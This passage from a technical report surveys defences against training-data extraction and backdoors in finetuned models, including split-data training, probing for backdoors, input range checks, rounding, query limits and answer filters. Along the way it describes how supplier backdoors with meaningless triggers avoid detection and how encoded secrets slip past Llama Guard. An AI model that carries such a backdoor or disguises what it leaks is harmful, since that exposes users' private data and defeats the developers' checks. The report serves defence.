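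The bound applies to one token at a time, so it weakens over longer passages. If an attacker has a similar model trained without the record, the bound limits their advantage on a rare token to a factor of 1.053, again multiplied by a ratio of geometric means. Over 50 such tokens, the factor of 1.053 alone grows to about 13, which is still little help in finding a passage that would otherwise be extremely improbable.

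The main tests used 3,000 examples in each half and 50 passes over the data, to encourage memorization. In one test the data were invented names with ten-digit ID numbers. In the others, the attacker had the beginning of a training text and took the model's next token as a guess.

| What the attacker got right | One copy alone | Combined model | One copy, on text it never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ID numbers | 73% | Under 0.1% | About 0% |
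| Next token, maths abstracts | 84% | 46% | 38% |
| Next token, stories | 92% | 60% | 45% |
| Next token, code | 84% | 60% | 51% |

The protection is nearly complete for random digits and partial for ordinary text. The combined model predicted new text at least as well as one copy, with 50% accuracy versus 47% on maths abstracts and 72% versus 67% on code. But each copy was trained on only half of the 6,000 examples, and the tests don't include a single model trained on all of them, which would be a fairer comparison.

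Training the two copies takes about as much computation in total as finetuning one model on all the data. Every answer then requires running both copies and the pretrained model, which can run in parallel on one graphics processor if it has enough memory.

The guarantee fails for a record that appears in both halves, even if the wording differs, so a developer with several chats from the same customer should put them all in one half. The developer must also keep the separate copies private.

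The inequality holds for any starting weights, including a dishonest supplier's, but a backdoor could make it much weaker. If the secret instruction makes the second copy assign very high probability to some other text, $t_q$ becomes tiny and the bound becomes large. Segal and colleagues tested only ordinary pretrained models, so we don't know how well their method works against Zhang and colleagues' backdoor.

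### Testing before release

A developer can check for a backdoor by asking the finetuned model for its training queries and comparing the answers with the real data. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B. For a backdoor triggered by an instruction in plain English, a differently worded request still recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from an untampered model, which would give a developer good reason to be suspicious.

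A careful supplier can avoid this by training the backdoor on a meaningless string. With such a backdoor, the string recovered 35.9% of the queries, but the plain request recovered only 6.2%. That is about 310 of 5,000 queries, compared with 230 for an untampered model, and a developer normally has no untampered version for comparison. A high recovery rate is therefore a reason not to release the model, but a low one doesn't rule out a backdoor. The test is still worth running because it also measures ordinary leakage.

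General backdoor detectors do no better against Li and colleagues' malicious code. One looks for out-of-place words in the input, but the attack still recovered 99.89% of the secrets. Another searches for inputs that would trigger the backdoor, but found none that worked.

Simple data traps are much easier for the developer to find, because the developer has the weights from before and after finetuning. For each first-layer unit, they can divide the change in the weights by the change in the bias. If the result is a recognizable training picture, the unit is a trap. A shut trap also stays off for every valid input, so the developer can delete every unit that never switches on for the data, with little risk to the model's performance. These checks follow from how the traps work, and they suit plain ReLU networks better than transformers, where the traps sit behind other layers and never switch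 off completely.

### Limiting what users can send

Reading a training input from a shut trap through queries requires pixel values that no valid picture contains. A service can block this with almost no drawback by rejecting such values or moving each one to the nearest valid value. If the service also accepts only the 256 standard pixel levels, it prevents the tiny input changes that the published attacks need to extract a ReLU network's parameters.

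Range checks are less reliable when valid inputs can be negative. Suppose a model takes 30 laboratory values, scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the service accepts anything from −3 to 3. An attacker can add a constant to the trap, as Feng and Tramèr did in their transformers, so that it reopens only if the product of the stored record and the query falls below −41. If the values are independent, the product of two real patients' records almost never falls that low. But if the attacker sets every value to either 3 or −3 at random, about one query in 160 reopens the trap. Each value in these queries passes the check, so the service would also have to reject implausible combinations of values.

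These limits don't protect a chatbot, because it accepts any text. They also don't stop membership tests on real records or the extraction of simple models. For example, an attacker can solve for the weights of a logistic regression using ordinary inputs.

### Returning less information

Rounding the scores hinders some extraction attacks more than others. Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving attack on softmax models worked equally well with scores rounded to four or five decimal places. With two or three places, it was less accurate but still far better than an attack using only labels. Rounding hindered their attacks on most decision trees more, because it gives different leaves the same score. It hinders the 2020 attack on ReLU networks still more, but Noman and colleagues advise against relying on rounding even in that case.

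Rounding the logits wouldn't hide a data trap, because an open trap changes them so much that the change would be visible even if they were rounded to whole numbers. The label alone may also reveal the trap.

Withholding scores makes parameter recovery much harder, especially for deep networks. Keeping the architecture secret or replacing ReLUs offers little protection against the attacks published in 2026.

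Training a model with differential privacy doesn't prevent others from recovering its parameters. A training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, yet anyone can recover the weights. This doesn't matter to a developer worried only about training records, because differentially private parameters reveal little about any one record.

### Limiting and watching queries

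A limit on queries works best against the attacks that are already the least practical. If each account can send 1,000 queries a day, one account would need the following times:

| Attack | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Average logistic regression, from scores | 41 | Less than a day |
| One data trap in a small image network | Up to 10,000 | 10 days |
| Backdoored chatbot, 50 opening words with 2,000 outputs each | 100,000 | 100 days |
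| Digit network with 100,480 parameters, from scores | 3 million | 8 years |
| Network with four hidden layers, from labels | 5.3 billion | 14,500 years |

An attacker can split the queries across many accounts. With 24,000 accounts, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, extracting the digit network would take 125 queries per account and finish within a day.

Monitoring can catch patterns that a simple limit misses. Parameter attacks send pairs of inputs that differ by a tiny amount, the trap read-out sends inputs that are zero except in one place, and Zhang and colleagues' attack repeats the same instruction thousands of times. If an attacker spreads these queries over several accounts, the service has to compare queries across accounts to recognize the pattern.

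The developer can also filter the answers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues had a second language model refuse suspicious prompts and rewrite answers that contained sensitive details. With GPT-4o mini as the filter, no IP or email addresses from the training data got through, but up to 6.7% of the software versions did. The filter refused 1.6% to 10% of harmless prompts, depending on the data, and took about 2.3 seconds per query. Using it also requires the developer to send possibly private text to another company. Mistral-7B, a filter the developer can run locally, took 3.2 seconds per query and let through up to about 11% of the software versions.

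Filters are weaker against an attacker who has prepared the model to disguise its answers. The safety filter Llama Guard missed 23% of the secrets that Li and colleagues' malicious code had planted in plain text, and 94% when the code stored them in an encoded form. A filter that compares answers with the training data word for word would have the same weakness.

| Measure | Attack blocked | Attack left | Cost |
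|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | Files altered by someone other than the supplier | Backdoors from the supplier | Very low |
| Refusing shipped code | Malicious code that comes with the model | Backdoors in the weights | Rules out some models |
| Loss on replies only | Most extraction of users' messages through the chatbot backdoor | Data traps, leaks from replies, malicious code | Low, except perhaps with very short replies |
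| Two models, each trained on half the data | Most word-for-word extraction of records in one half | Records in both halves; effect on backdoors unknown | Three models run for every answer |
| DP-SGD | All attacks on single examples, up to the limit set by ε | Facts repeated in many examples, code that disables it | Often a large loss of accuracy |
| Probing with plain requests | Backdoors with plain-language instructions, if the developer acts on the result | Backdoors with made-up triggers | Low |
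| Inspecting changes in the weights | Simple data traps | Chatbot backdoors, traps in transformers | Low |
| Accepting only valid inputs | Trap read-out and published attacks on ReLU networks' parameters | Attacks through text, membership tests, extraction of simple models | Very low |
| Rounding scores | The original 2020 attack | Data traps, most equation-solving | Slightly less detail for users |
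| Returning only labels | Attacks that need scores | Slower label-only attacks, probably data traps | Users lose the scores |
| Query limits and monitoring | Very large attacks from few accounts | Small attacks, attacks spread over many accounts | Inconvenience for heavy users |
| Filtering answers | Most secrets in a recognizable form | Encoded secrets | 2 to 3 seconds per query, some wrongly refused prompts |
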